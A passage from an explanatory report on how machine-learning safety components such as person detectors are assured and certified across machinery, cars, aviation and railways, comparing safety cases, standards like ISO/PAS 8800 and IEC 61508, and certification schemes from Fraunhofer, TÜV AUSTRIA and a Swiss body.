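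People who did not develop the network then assemble the evaluation images. They add extreme cases and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A method called DeepCert increases a disturbance until the network fails, and the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the haze result can't show that without a comparable figure for drivers. That haze level is also a setting for altering images, while the vehicle's operator needs a limit in metres of visibility.

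Mitigation begins when a test finds a limit. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI's developers to report known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. These engineers could change the design, ask for more data or bar the vehicle from driving in fog above a certain density. The cycle then starts again. If another company buys the network, it needs the same list of weaknesses.

### From a safety claim to a number

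Every stage of Hawkins's case contributes a fragment to an assurance argument, also called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Developers begin with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and keep dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can directly confirm each one.

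In the example of the robot arm with a one-metre zone, people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the detector takes 0.1 seconds to process a frame. We assume that the camera takes 20 frames per second. The top claim, that the moving arm does not hit anyone who walks towards it, depends on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
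| The arm stops within 0.3 seconds of the signal | Stopping tests with the heaviest load | Integrator |
| The electronics deliver the signal | Conventional functional safety assessment | Supplier and integrator |
| People approach no faster than 1.6 metres per second | Observation of the site, rules for staff | Integrator |
| Light, clothing and camera view are within the ODD | Survey of the site | Integrator |
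| The detector recognises a person soon enough | Tests with people entering the zone | Supplier, for the stated ODD |

"Soon enough" is too vague to test. A person crosses the zone in 0.625 seconds. Subtracting 0.3 seconds for the arm and 0.1 seconds for processing leaves 0.225 seconds in which the camera must capture a recognisable image of the person. At 20 frames per second, that is at least four frames. The claim can now read: within the stated ODD, the detector misses a person in every one of the first four frames in at most 1 of 10,000 entries. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and in practice it has to come from the risk assessment. A test could disprove this claim, but not the vaguer claim that "the detector is reliable".

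The example also shows how a change outside the machine-learning component can invalidate the supplier's evidence. If the integrator installs the heavier arm, which takes a second to stop, the zone must grow to about 2.1 metres to leave the same four frames. The network is unchanged, but it may now have to recognise people further from the camera, where they look smaller. The supplier's test results still count only if the tests covered that distance.

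Lee and colleagues doubt that classical safety cases are enough for AI. Such cases depend on a precise specification and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training, and a model's owner may update it without asking the companies that use it. These objections apply most strongly to generative models, which are Lee and colleagues' main focus. A frozen detector with a single task comes closer to meeting the requirements of a classical safety case, although it still has no complete specification.

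### Can an assessor rely on the argument alone?

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions assurance arguments, as Locherer and colleagues acknowledge. They nevertheless regard a good argument as the missing link between a learned component and a notified body. The assessor should be able to see easily that the risk is tolerable, without a cumbersome test of the complete system. For this the argument has to be "efficient", which for Locherer and colleagues means four things:

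- it grows out of a development process organised around the argument, with tools and methods that others have already qualified and that the developer can reuse;
- its claims are precise enough to measure;
- an outsider can understand and validate the model and the assumptions about its task and surroundings;
- the reasoning from evidence to claim is rigorous.

An assessor can check much of this by reading the documents. The four-frame claim is precise because it specifies an event, a condition and a limit. Anyone can repeat the subtraction that gave 0.225 seconds, or notice that nobody tested the arm with its heaviest load. Records show whether the supplier followed its process.

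The assumptions are harder to check, because the documents show whether the operational design domain includes reflective vests but not whether the people in the supplier's tests resemble those in real factories. A desk review is weakest at checking the evidence itself. A report of three failures in 50,000 entries looks the same whether the test was demanding or some of the test images had leaked into the training data. To find out, the assessor has to inspect samples, check labels and run the network on images the supplier has never seen. Using the secret datasets that Locherer and colleagues suggest for certification authorities would amount to retesting the component.

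An assessor with a good argument can probably avoid retesting the whole machine, but should not certify the network without testing it. This would still save considerable work, because one test of each network version could serve hundreds of machines, and each machine's assessor could concentrate on stopping times and site conditions. Locherer and colleagues derive their four properties by reasoning and do not report a trial with a notified body. They also concede that such arguments are difficult even for conventional software.

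Locherer and colleagues advise starting with small, well-understood networks and building a shared catalogue of which models work for which tasks and environments. Large companies could spread the cost of qualified tools over many products, but smaller ones, which make up most of the machinery sector, might struggle to afford them. Locherer and colleagues also want the claims to be checked continually in operation using safety performance indicators, such as how often the detector misses a person in successive frames.

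### Aviation

Aviation grades systems by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E. Its software rules rely on tracing requirements to code as heavily as IEC 61508 does, so learned components cause the same problem there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance", the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required on new or disturbed inputs. EASA adds a second V, for data and training, to the usual V-shaped development process, which makes a W. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must also write a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned part, in finer detail than the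 one for the whole system. They use it to determine which data they need and whether the data are complete. EASA sets the objectives but does not specify the methods for reaching them.

EASA's guidance on reuse is strict. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, any change to the hardware or software that runs the network requires the developer to analyse which objectives it must demonstrate again, so an earlier certification does not automatically carry over. For now, EASA also excludes learned parts at levels A and B, and any not trained by offline supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples before it enters service.

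The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. In one of them, Collins used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only a small part of the software. The case was favourable because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, whose answers engineers can compare with the network's. Werner and colleagues describe a similar situation in collision avoidance, where a network compresses a large table of precalculated advice and the table provides the correct answers. There is no equivalent algorithm or table for correctly identifying which pixels in an image show a person.

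A joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, could give the two regulators a common approach. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning, to networks that no longer change in use, and to level C or below. The first issue excludes information security and human factors. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

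The standard's target date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, and the presentation in August 2025 gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later page that announces a meeting for 7 December 2026, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

Publication would not resolve the FAA's concern, reported by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that the draft emphasizes the development process over the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for each system on matters such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The concern is reasonable for reused components, because records of a careful development process are weak evidence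 of how a component will perform in a new setting.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act (EASA, 2026). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for individual fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September. EASA also invited comments until 12 August on a new draft of its guidance (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and operations where the human user is remote or absent. Until the rules are final, EASA handles early applications through special conditions based on its guidance.

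### Railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that the rail industry uses AI only in functions that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance. They conclude that nobody can show that an algorithm complies until the necessary standards exist.

Existing railway standards, including EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, tie safety integrity levels (SILs) to tolerable hazard rates. Hazards caused by a SIL 1 function must occur less than once in 100,000 hours, and those caused by a SIL 4 function less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. On the Copenhagen metro, the functions that keep trains apart and control their speed are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3.

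Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these rates with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The rates count hazards per hour, while accuracy measures correct answers per input, but a rough conversion supports their point. A camera that takes ten pictures a second and misjudges 1% of them makes 360 errors an hour. Combining many frames or adding a second sensor would filter out most of these errors, but even SIL 1 would require filtering out nearly all of them, and errors that recur in frame after frame are the hardest to remove.

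DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from May 2025, sets out how to define and maintain an operational design domain (ODD) for railway AI, but defining the ODD does not show how well a neural network performs within it. In 1991, railway engineers described an expert system for interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, that used rules people could read. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues believe that, for now, using models that are interpretable by design is the only safe way to get trustworthy explanations. Such models suit problems with a few measured quantities better than tasks like finding a person on the track in a camera image.

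In their view, the aerospace and car industries are ahead because their engineers have explicit requirements. This is fair for cars, which have ISO/PAS 8800. In aviation, EASA's requirements are still proposals, and the Collins network only advises a pilot. A supplier with a person detector certified for factories could offer a train manufacturer its test results, ODD and assurance argument, but the manufacturer would have no railway standard for learned components to judge them against.

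## Assessment catalogues and certification schemes

Railway engineering and other fields lack a finished standard for learned components. In many fields, assessors work from catalogues of criteria that research institutes and certification companies have compiled.

### Criteria, tools and registers

An assessment catalogue is a structured list of criteria and required evidence that an assessor works through to judge one AI system. The word "catalogue" has several meanings in this field, and a buyer who confuses them may mistake a listing for an assessment.

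A tool catalogue helps engineers build and test AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one online, the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Each entry describes a tool or metric but does not certify products made with it.

Confiance.ai, a French research programme of industrial companies and public institutes, produced an engineering method and a tool catalogue. The method extends ordinary systems engineering to learned components. Engineers specify the task and the ODD, prepare the data, train and test the model, and then maintain it in operation. The catalogue has nine sets of components, which the European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains. Most of these components are tools for building and testing AI, not certified parts that an integrator can build into a machine. For example, some check a dataset or measure how a network responds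 to noisy images. The supplier of a person detector could use these tools to produce evidence for an assessor, as companies did in Confiance.ai's industrial trials.

A register would list products that have already passed an assessment. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has an online form where buyers can enter the details of a supplier's certificate to confirm it, but the form is little help in finding certified detectors. It is unclear whether anyone keeps a public list of certified AI components covering multiple certifiers. Buyers should therefore ask the supplier for the certificate and check it with the body that issued it.

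### The Fraunhofer catalogue, step by step

The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is about 160 pages long. It is for assessors and for developers, who can use it to prepare their documentation.

The assessor first has to establish what to assess. Poretschkin and colleagues use "AI component" narrowly, to mean the trained model and the processing immediately before and after it. The "embedding" is the surrounding conventional software and equipment that feeds the model and acts on its output. The catalogue covers the "AI application", which is the two together, doing a particular job in a particular setting. For the person detector, the network is part of the AI component, while the program that detects a camera failure and sends the stop signal belongs to the embedding.

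This choice limits how far a result can apply to other applications, because the tests require a working application, in some cases one already installed in the real environment or the end product. The catalogue also does not address how several learned components interact. If a robot cell combined a neural network for camera images with one for radar data, an assessor could examine each network but would need another method for the combination.

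The assessor rates the protection requirement for each of the catalogue's six dimensions as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause, and skips any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if an application's errors did no harm, random outputs would serve just as well. The detector's reliability requirement is high because a person it misses could be injured. Assessors can often skip fairness for industrial applications that neither process personal data nor significantly affect people. That exemption hardly applies to the detector, because its camera films workers and its output determines whether the arm stops for them.

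**Risks and objectives.** Each remaining dimension has several risk areas. Reliability has five, and for the detector they could include the following problems:

- it misses a worker in ordinary conditions;
- it misses a worker because of glare or a dirty lens;
- it gives a meaningless answer when smoke fills the hall, a situation outside its ODD;
- it reports high confidence in a wrong answer;
- it gets worse after the factory introduces new workwear.

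For each relevant risk, the developer states how much residual risk is acceptable and what would keep the risk below that level.

**Measurable targets.** The developer then turns the objectives into criteria, with numbers where possible. The catalogue lists common metrics but sets no pass marks, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation, for which a German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The developer of the detector has to choose a metric, set a target range and justify both. The developer must also show that the data cover the application domain. If the domain is described by only a few measured quantities, the developer can divide it into a grid and check that every cell contains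 data. Where no such measure is feasible, the catalogue allows a reasoned argument instead.

Measures to control the risks can apply to the data, the AI component, its embedding in the system or the system's operation. As evidence, developers provide documentation, test reports and process descriptions. For the detector's training images, the developer would document their source, how people checked the labels and how the team kept test images out of the training set. Developers do not have to take every measure in the catalogue, but those they take must together reduce the risk enough.

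The part on functional safety is the most useful for a robot arm. The developer must name a response for every type of fault that the embedding should catch. A fault-tolerant response keeps basic functions going through a brief failure, for example by relying on the last good images. A fail-safe response puts the system in a safe state, for example by stopping the arm. The developer must set a maximum response time for each and specify when the system switches from the fault-tolerant response to the fail-safe one. In the earlier one-metre zone example, the detector had about four frames in which to recognise a person. Bridging a camera failure of 0.1 seconds would use up two of them, leaving very little room for fault tolerance.

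The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues excludes collisions with people whom the AI has detected correctly, because the AI has not malfunctioned. Such a collision can happen, for example, when the braking distance is too long. The catalogue also excludes code quality and hardware security. It therefore supplements conventional functional safety work and does not replace it.

**Overall judgement.** The assessor judges each dimension from its risk areas, and then the whole application from its dimensions. The application is trustworthy if all remaining risks are negligible, and not trustworthy if any is unacceptable. In between, it can still pass if its developer plausibly shows that the remaining risks cannot be reduced without making another dimension worse. This flexibility makes sense for a credit-scoring system, where fairness and accuracy can conflict. An assessor should be much more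 reluctant to use it for a safety function, because the machine's risk assessment has already set how often the function may fail.

An assessor can base the assessment on whether the developer's documents are complete and plausible, or can run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say give a higher level of assurance. An application can also pass before it goes into operation, because the assessor then considers only whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient.

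If the supplier sells the detector to a second factory, the records of the data, labels and network tests remain usable. The assessor has to re-examine the protection requirements, target values, domain coverage and embedding, because these depend on the site. The catalogue does not separate these two groups of evidence, so a supplier who wants to reuse an assessment would benefit from filing them separately from the start.

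### What a trial of the catalogue found

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to RIOT, an art installation. A webcam films a viewer's face, a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot of a film changes in response. They chose an installed system partly because the catalogue requires a defined setting, which a network on its own lacks.

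Nobody was still developing the software, so the team had to fill gaps in the documentation with assumptions, such as which version of the network the artist had used. They rated transparency and safety as low and the other four dimensions as medium, and examined only reliability and fairness. The system failed because its documentation was incomplete, nobody had tested its robustness, and its makers had not defined any measure of fairness. Autischer and colleagues found that the catalogue gave the work a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use.

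For the 2026 study, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the network so that they could correct its faults, and then assessed it again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in the chosen emotion | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original looked mediocre but usable on paper, since guessing among four emotions would be right about 25% of the time. Tests then showed that the network was almost undecided about every face. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers:

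H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four answers, the highest possible value is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the original's 1.38 means it gave each emotion nearly the same probability. The usual accuracy figures did not show this. Autischer and colleagues conclude that documents and technical tests complement each other, and that an assessor who relies on documents can miss serious problems.

The low confidence may have had a simpler cause than they suggest. They trained the original network with a method that rewards the direction of its output and ignores the size, so its outputs were not meant to be probabilities. Rescaling them might have raised the confidence without changing any answers.

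The improved version has the opposite problem, overconfidence. If both figures come from the same images, its confidence averages 78.7%, but only 68.2% of its predictions are correct. The study counts the higher confidence as an improvement. In a person detector, overconfidence would be dangerous if the integrator's software slowed the arm only when the network reported low confidence.

The gain in accuracy is also not strictly measured, because the first figure comes from validation data and the second from a test, and because the team added a third collection of photographs. The enlarged dataset had 23,630 original images, and altered copies, such as darkened pictures and faces with simulated head coverings, brought the total to 259,930.

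The improved network passed on both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, which the team had to set itself because the catalogue contains none, but fell below it for people aged 70 or over (45.6%) and for blurred images (54.9%). Autischer and colleagues accepted the first result because older people are not the installation's main audience, and the second because the operator can keep the camera in focus. They add that in other settings the weakness with older people would have to be solved before certification.

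A museum with many older visitors could therefore use the team's test results but not its verdict. The same would apply to a detector that performed poorly for people in wheelchairs but passed because the first factory employed none. An integrator needs the results for each group and condition, and the assessor's reasons for accepting the weak ones.

The fairness results also rely on estimated data. The photographs carried no information on age, sex or ethnic origin, so the team used software to estimate it, and errors in those estimates would distort the accuracy figures for each group. The largest gap between ethnic groups was 7.85 percentage points. The team, which was assessing its own system, judged this acceptable without needing outside approval.

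### Schemes that issue certificates

TÜV AUSTRIA goes further than Fraunhofer by issuing a certificate, Trusted AI. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced the certification catalogue, which has one part with requirements and another with instructions for auditors. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) trace the catalogue's development to 2019, when the company began working with machine-learning researchers in Linz.

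The scheme centres on what Schweighofer and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. The developer first defines the application domain statistically, which for the detector means stating which people appear in which conditions, and how often. The developer then derives minimum performance requirements from the risk. Finally, the finished model must meet these requirements in a statistical test on independent samples from the domain. The sampling matters because a miss rate measured on hand-picked images is a poor estimate of the miss rate in a factory.

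This is stricter than letting the developer justify a choice of test data in words, but it makes the domain of a reusable component hard to choose. If a supplier defines one domain that covers all its customers, the detector might pass on average but fail badly in the one factory where most workers wear reflective vests. A narrower domain would make the result more informative but valid for fewer buyers. A sensible compromise would be to require a minimum performance under each important condition as well as on average.

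According to TÜV AUSTRIA, the procedure begins with a check of the requirements. Auditors then study documents and interview the developers, and technical inspectors examine the machine-learning files and the protection against manipulation. After issuing the certificate, the company conducts a yearly monitoring audit and recertifies the system after three years. The audit has 21 categories for secure software, 12 for the function of the AI, 9 for ethics and 14 for data protection. For now the scheme accepts only systems trained by supervised learning, so most person detectors would be eligible.

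The certificate confirms the robustness, safety and suitability of an AI application for defined uses. A component could probably qualify if its supplier defined the use closely enough, but the certificate would cover only that use. An integrator would still need a SIL or PL for the complete safety function.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) described the certificate as the only one on the market that covered the quality of the final product as well as the development process. It also mentioned experience from "a number of pilot projects", and Schweighofer and colleagues report several audits of systems in production. Recurring faults included test data that had leaked into training, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of checks for changes in the incoming data. A buyer of safety components should ask whether any of the audited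 systems protected people from a machine, because auditors who have worked on other systems, such as document classifiers, may have little practice in judging stopping times.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the criteria are. Autischer and colleagues could not use the full catalogue for their trial because it was not publicly accessible. The 2021 paper invited readers to request the requirements by email.

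### The Swiss scheme

*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with CertX, a Swiss certification body for functional safety and cyber security. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to derive objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". One objective is that the applicant defines metrics for performance and reliability. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, justifies the choice, and states the expected results on the training, validation and test data.

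| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cyber security | 5 | 17 |

Only 2 of the 139 objectives concern safety. Many of the reliability objectives also matter for safety, and a conventional assessment would cover the rest of the machine. Even so, a certificate under this scheme is not evidence that anyone has examined a safety function in depth.

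The applicant makes the first risk assessment, and the certifier verifies it. The process starts from the overall system and the AI's role in it, so it also covers a system in a given use. But many of the technical means of compliance apply to the model itself, and a supplier could present the evidence for these again to the next customer's assessor.

Forster and colleagues have worked more than Fraunhofer on linking requirements to tests. They identified 95 technical methods and more than 55 metrics for reliability, and selected 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical trials. Their software runs the chosen tests automatically whenever someone changes the model or the data. Developers can use it to track their own compliance, and certifiers to test a client's model.

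Forster and colleagues tried the workflow on two applications, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. The second is closer to industrial safety, but they used it to test the methods and do not report a SIL or PL for it. The scheme did not yet include fairness or data privacy.

The TÜV organisations are also preparing a joint programme, which is due to start regular operation in 2027. A common scheme could spare suppliers from preparing different evidence for each company. Its effect on reuse will depend on whether it certifies components with a stated ODD or only complete systems for a single use.

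The existing catalogues and schemes compare as follows.

| | Fraunhofer catalogue | Trusted AI | Swiss scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | AI application in its setting | AI application for defined uses | AI system and its role in a larger system |
| Who examines it | Developer or outside assessor | The certification company's auditors | Certification body, using the applicant's risk assessment |
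| Main evidence | Documents, test reports, planned processes | Documents, interviews, technical inspection, tests on independent samples | Documents, processes, automated technical tests |
| Outcome | Reasoned judgement of trustworthiness | Certificate of robustness, safety and suitability | Certificate based on the scheme's objectives |
| Component on its own | No | Only for a defined use | No, but much of the evidence concerns the model |

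### The case for independent certification

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers need independent certificates because they cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones. The paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, is advocacy and covers AI in general, but its argument also applies to industrial AI components.

Suppose one supplier spends a year testing its detector on kneeling and partly hidden workers, while a competitor tests only on people standing in plain view. Both advertise reliable detection. A buyer who cannot check either claim will not pay extra for the first detector, so the first supplier cannot recover the cost of the additional testing. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car.

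Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that publishing test results can harm a careful supplier. Competitors and anyone who sues the company can use a list of known weaknesses, while a supplier that publishes nothing avoids both problems. Buyers also cannot be sure that the published results are correct. A certifier could check them and, if necessary, keep the details confidential.

Certification can spread without being compulsory. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, a voluntary American standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data. It became practically obligatory when large customers began to demand a SOC 2 report before signing contracts. A few large vehicle or robot manufacturers could make certification practically obligatory for suppliers of learned components by demanding it in the same way.

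Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to evaluate deployed systems, including the users, the surroundings and the monitoring after release, because tests of a model alone miss what determines its effects. By that standard, a component certificate issued before anyone has chosen a factory can never be sufficient. It can still confirm what the supplier measured within a stated ODD, while the integrator assesses the conditions in the factory.

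They also compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits anyone. This gap matters less for a safety component than for a chatbot or a teaching aid, because a safety component's benefit is preventing accidents.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the metrics are too immature for a certificate to mean much. Forster and colleagues concede that there is no universally accepted metric for fairness and that human oversight is hard to test automatically. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. They propose several levels of certificate, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence and thresholds rising as the methods improve.

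The reply relies on the example of leading AI laboratories, and a small maker of industrial cameras may have far fewer records. But the objection is weaker for a person detector, because everyone understands what a missed person is. The difficulty is collecting enough representative encounters to measure a low miss rate, which better metrics would not solve.

A second worry is that checklists reward paperwork, so a supplier with good technical writers could do better in a document review than one with a better detector. The emotion-recognition trial supports this worry, since the original network's accuracy figures did not show that its outputs were indecisive, and the team found this only by running more tests. Certifiers can address the problem by testing the product themselves. TÜV AUSTRIA includes a technical inspection and the Swiss scheme has software for testing, but independent testing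 is optional under the Fraunhofer catalogue. A buyer should therefore ask which tests the assessor ran and who chose the test images. The documents are still necessary because testing the finished network would not reveal where the training images came from.

Some would also prefer to leave the matter to the law, which has democratic authority and can force companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that legislation sets a minimum and often arrives late. Legislation and voluntary certification overlap in machinery, where EU law already requires a notified body to examine some safety components that use machine learning. A voluntary certificate cannot replace that examination, although its test reports might shorten it.

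The hardest objection to answer is that the supplier pays the assessor, so a certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Some certifiers also sell advice. TÜV AUSTRIA offers preparation for certification under its own Trusted AI scheme, and says its joint venture TRUSTIFAI supports clients from before a project begins. Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, and a separate company can give it, but an auditor may still find it awkward to fail a product that a sister company helped design.

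Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture certification bodies. They recommend governance in the public interest, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Consistency checks would be especially useful for learned components. An oversight body could send the same detector to several certifiers and compare their verdicts, which would expose leniency and vague criteria.

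Accreditation provides some of this oversight. ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for bodies that certify products, bars a certifier from consulting for the clients whose products it certifies. When a related company gives the advice, the standard also restricts the certifier's staff from working on both the advice and the certification. But an accreditation covers only the activities in its scope. Accreditation to audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not cover testing detectors. Buyers should check that the scope includes product certification and the scheme named on the certificate, and ask who did the technical tests.

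## Packaging a component for reuse

Most assessment catalogues are designed for assessing an AI application in its setting, so they are of limited use to a supplier that wants one assessment to cover a few hundred factories. Engineers in conventional safety work have long dealt with this problem, because suppliers of microcontrollers, operating systems and sensors often finish a part before anyone has designed the machine that will use it. This is called out-of-context development. The industrial, automotive and aviation rules for such parts divide the work between supplier and integrator differently.

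### The safety manual in IEC 61508

An integrator needs to know how the part fails, what the rest of the safety function looks like, where the machine will run, and who will inspect and maintain it. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) points out that the supplier typically knows only how the part fails, while the integrator knows the rest but not how the part works internally. To give the integrator the missing information, IEC 61508 requires suppliers to provide a safety manual with every part they call compliant. The standard does not require a certificate, and a part with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply.

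For hardware, the manual lists the ways the part can fail, an estimated rate for each, the failures that built-in diagnostics detect, and the maintenance those rates depend on. For software, it covers the specification, the interfaces, the computing resources, the safe state and the developers' assumptions. The supplier must justify these claims. The integrator then decides which failures are dangerous, because that depends on the application. A false alarm only delays work at a robot arm but could make a walking robot fall. The integrator must also determine the SIL of the whole safety function.

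The 61508 Association warns that figures on a certificate may describe a single best-case configuration. It adds that engineers can predict failure rates only to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, the Sonair certificate's figure of 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours is far more precise than any such prediction can be.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is set to keep the manual. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the software part, has a binding annex on the manual. In May 2026, IEC registered the final text of the hardware part for formal approval. According to the draft scope on BSI's website, the new edition covers Class II AI algorithms only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is unfinished. A person detector is in Class II at best, so its supplier has no agreed list of what the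 manual should contain.

### Safety elements out of context

Under ISO 26262, the car industry standard, a part of this kind is known as a safety element out of context. Normally the carmaker analyses the hazards of a specific vehicle and derives requirements from them. A supplier without a specific vehicle assumes a plausible one, along with its hazards, its safety goals and a target automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D.

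Intertek distinguishes two sets of assumptions. Assumptions of use concern what the vehicle must do for the part, such as responding within a certain time or providing a second safety mechanism. Assumptions of environment concern conditions such as voltage, communication protocols and temperature. The supplier tests the part against the requirements it derived from these assumptions, and hands over its analyses and a safety manual. It must also name and justify each step of the standard that it left out. The ASIL becomes valid only after the carmaker has checked the assumptions and tested the complete vehicle.

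Intertek reports that most integration problems occur because integrators violate assumptions in the safety manual, not because of technical failures. It gives no figures and sells help with this work, but if it is right, integrators overlook even assumptions the supplier has written down.

A component developed this way for cars can also go into a robot or a battery storage system. Someone then has to revalidate the assumptions, recalculate the safety metrics where necessary and rewrite the safety case for the other industry's standards.

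### Software that already exists

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (ISO/PAS 8926, 2024) covers software whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. The software's supplier may hand over very little, so the integrator has to judge how likely hidden faults are.

The integrator rates the software's provenance as P1 if there is evidence that its developers followed a suitable standard, P2 if the gaps in their process are acceptable, and P3 otherwise. It rates complexity as C1 if no measure indicates high complexity, C2 if complexity is high but acceptable, and C3 otherwise. With a few exceptions, these ratings determine the next step.

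| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes through the ordinary ISO 26262 procedure for qualifying software components. Class II software needs a closer evaluation of its design and additional verification. In both classes, the integrator must analyse how the software will behave on the target hardware, including timing, configuration data and any functions the vehicle does not use.

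Suppose an integrator downloads a detection network and can find out nothing about how its developers worked, so the network is rated P3. ISO defines complexity as difficulty in understanding and verifying software. By that definition the network is probably C3, and its use is therefore not recommended. But ISO's examples of complexity measures include the number of lines of code and the number of independent paths through it. Both would be low for the short program that runs the network, because the complexity is in the weights. Relying on those measures would give C1 and Class II, so the integrator should choose measures that take the weights into account.

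### Reusable software in aircraft

The FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) has the most detailed division of labour. The FAA still lists it as active. It covers software such as operating systems and communication protocols, and uses the objectives of DO-178B, an aviation software standard.

For each objective, the developer states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, the assumptions and evidence behind the claim, and what the integrator still has to do. It can claim full credit only if nothing remains for the integrator. For example, a developer might claim full credit for reviewing its source code but none for timing on an aircraft computer it has never used. The developer also supplies a data sheet listing the component's functions, limitations, assumptions and unresolved problems.

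The integrator validates the assumptions, completes the remaining objectives and repeats the tests that depend on the target computer, such as timing and memory tests. The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that uses the component. Later projects can then use the unchanged component within the letter's limitations without another FAA review of the component's data, provided no new concerns arise. But under the letter, acceptance in one project does not count as approval in another.

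Two of the circular's provisions would suit learned components particularly well. A developer can put confidential material in escrow, where the authority can inspect it but the customer receives no copy. The supplier of a person detector could put its training images in escrow this way. The developer must also keep a list of all companies that use the component and set up a way to share reports of problems in service. If one factory found that the detector missed people wearing a certain vest, the others would learn of it.

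### Assumptions and guarantees

All these arrangements have the form of an assume-guarantee contract. If the assumptions A hold, the component provides the guarantee G:

A ⇒ G

The integrator has to show that its own system satisfies A, and that G, together with what the other parts guarantee, is enough to meet the system's safety requirement. For the robot arm, G could be the four-frame claim, with its limit of 1 missed person in 10,000 entries. Even if A and G both hold, the zone may be too short for a slower arm.

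Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for automated driving lacked an argument linking safety requirements for the whole vehicle to performance requirements for the perception component. Their paper, *The missing link*, proposes a template for that argument.

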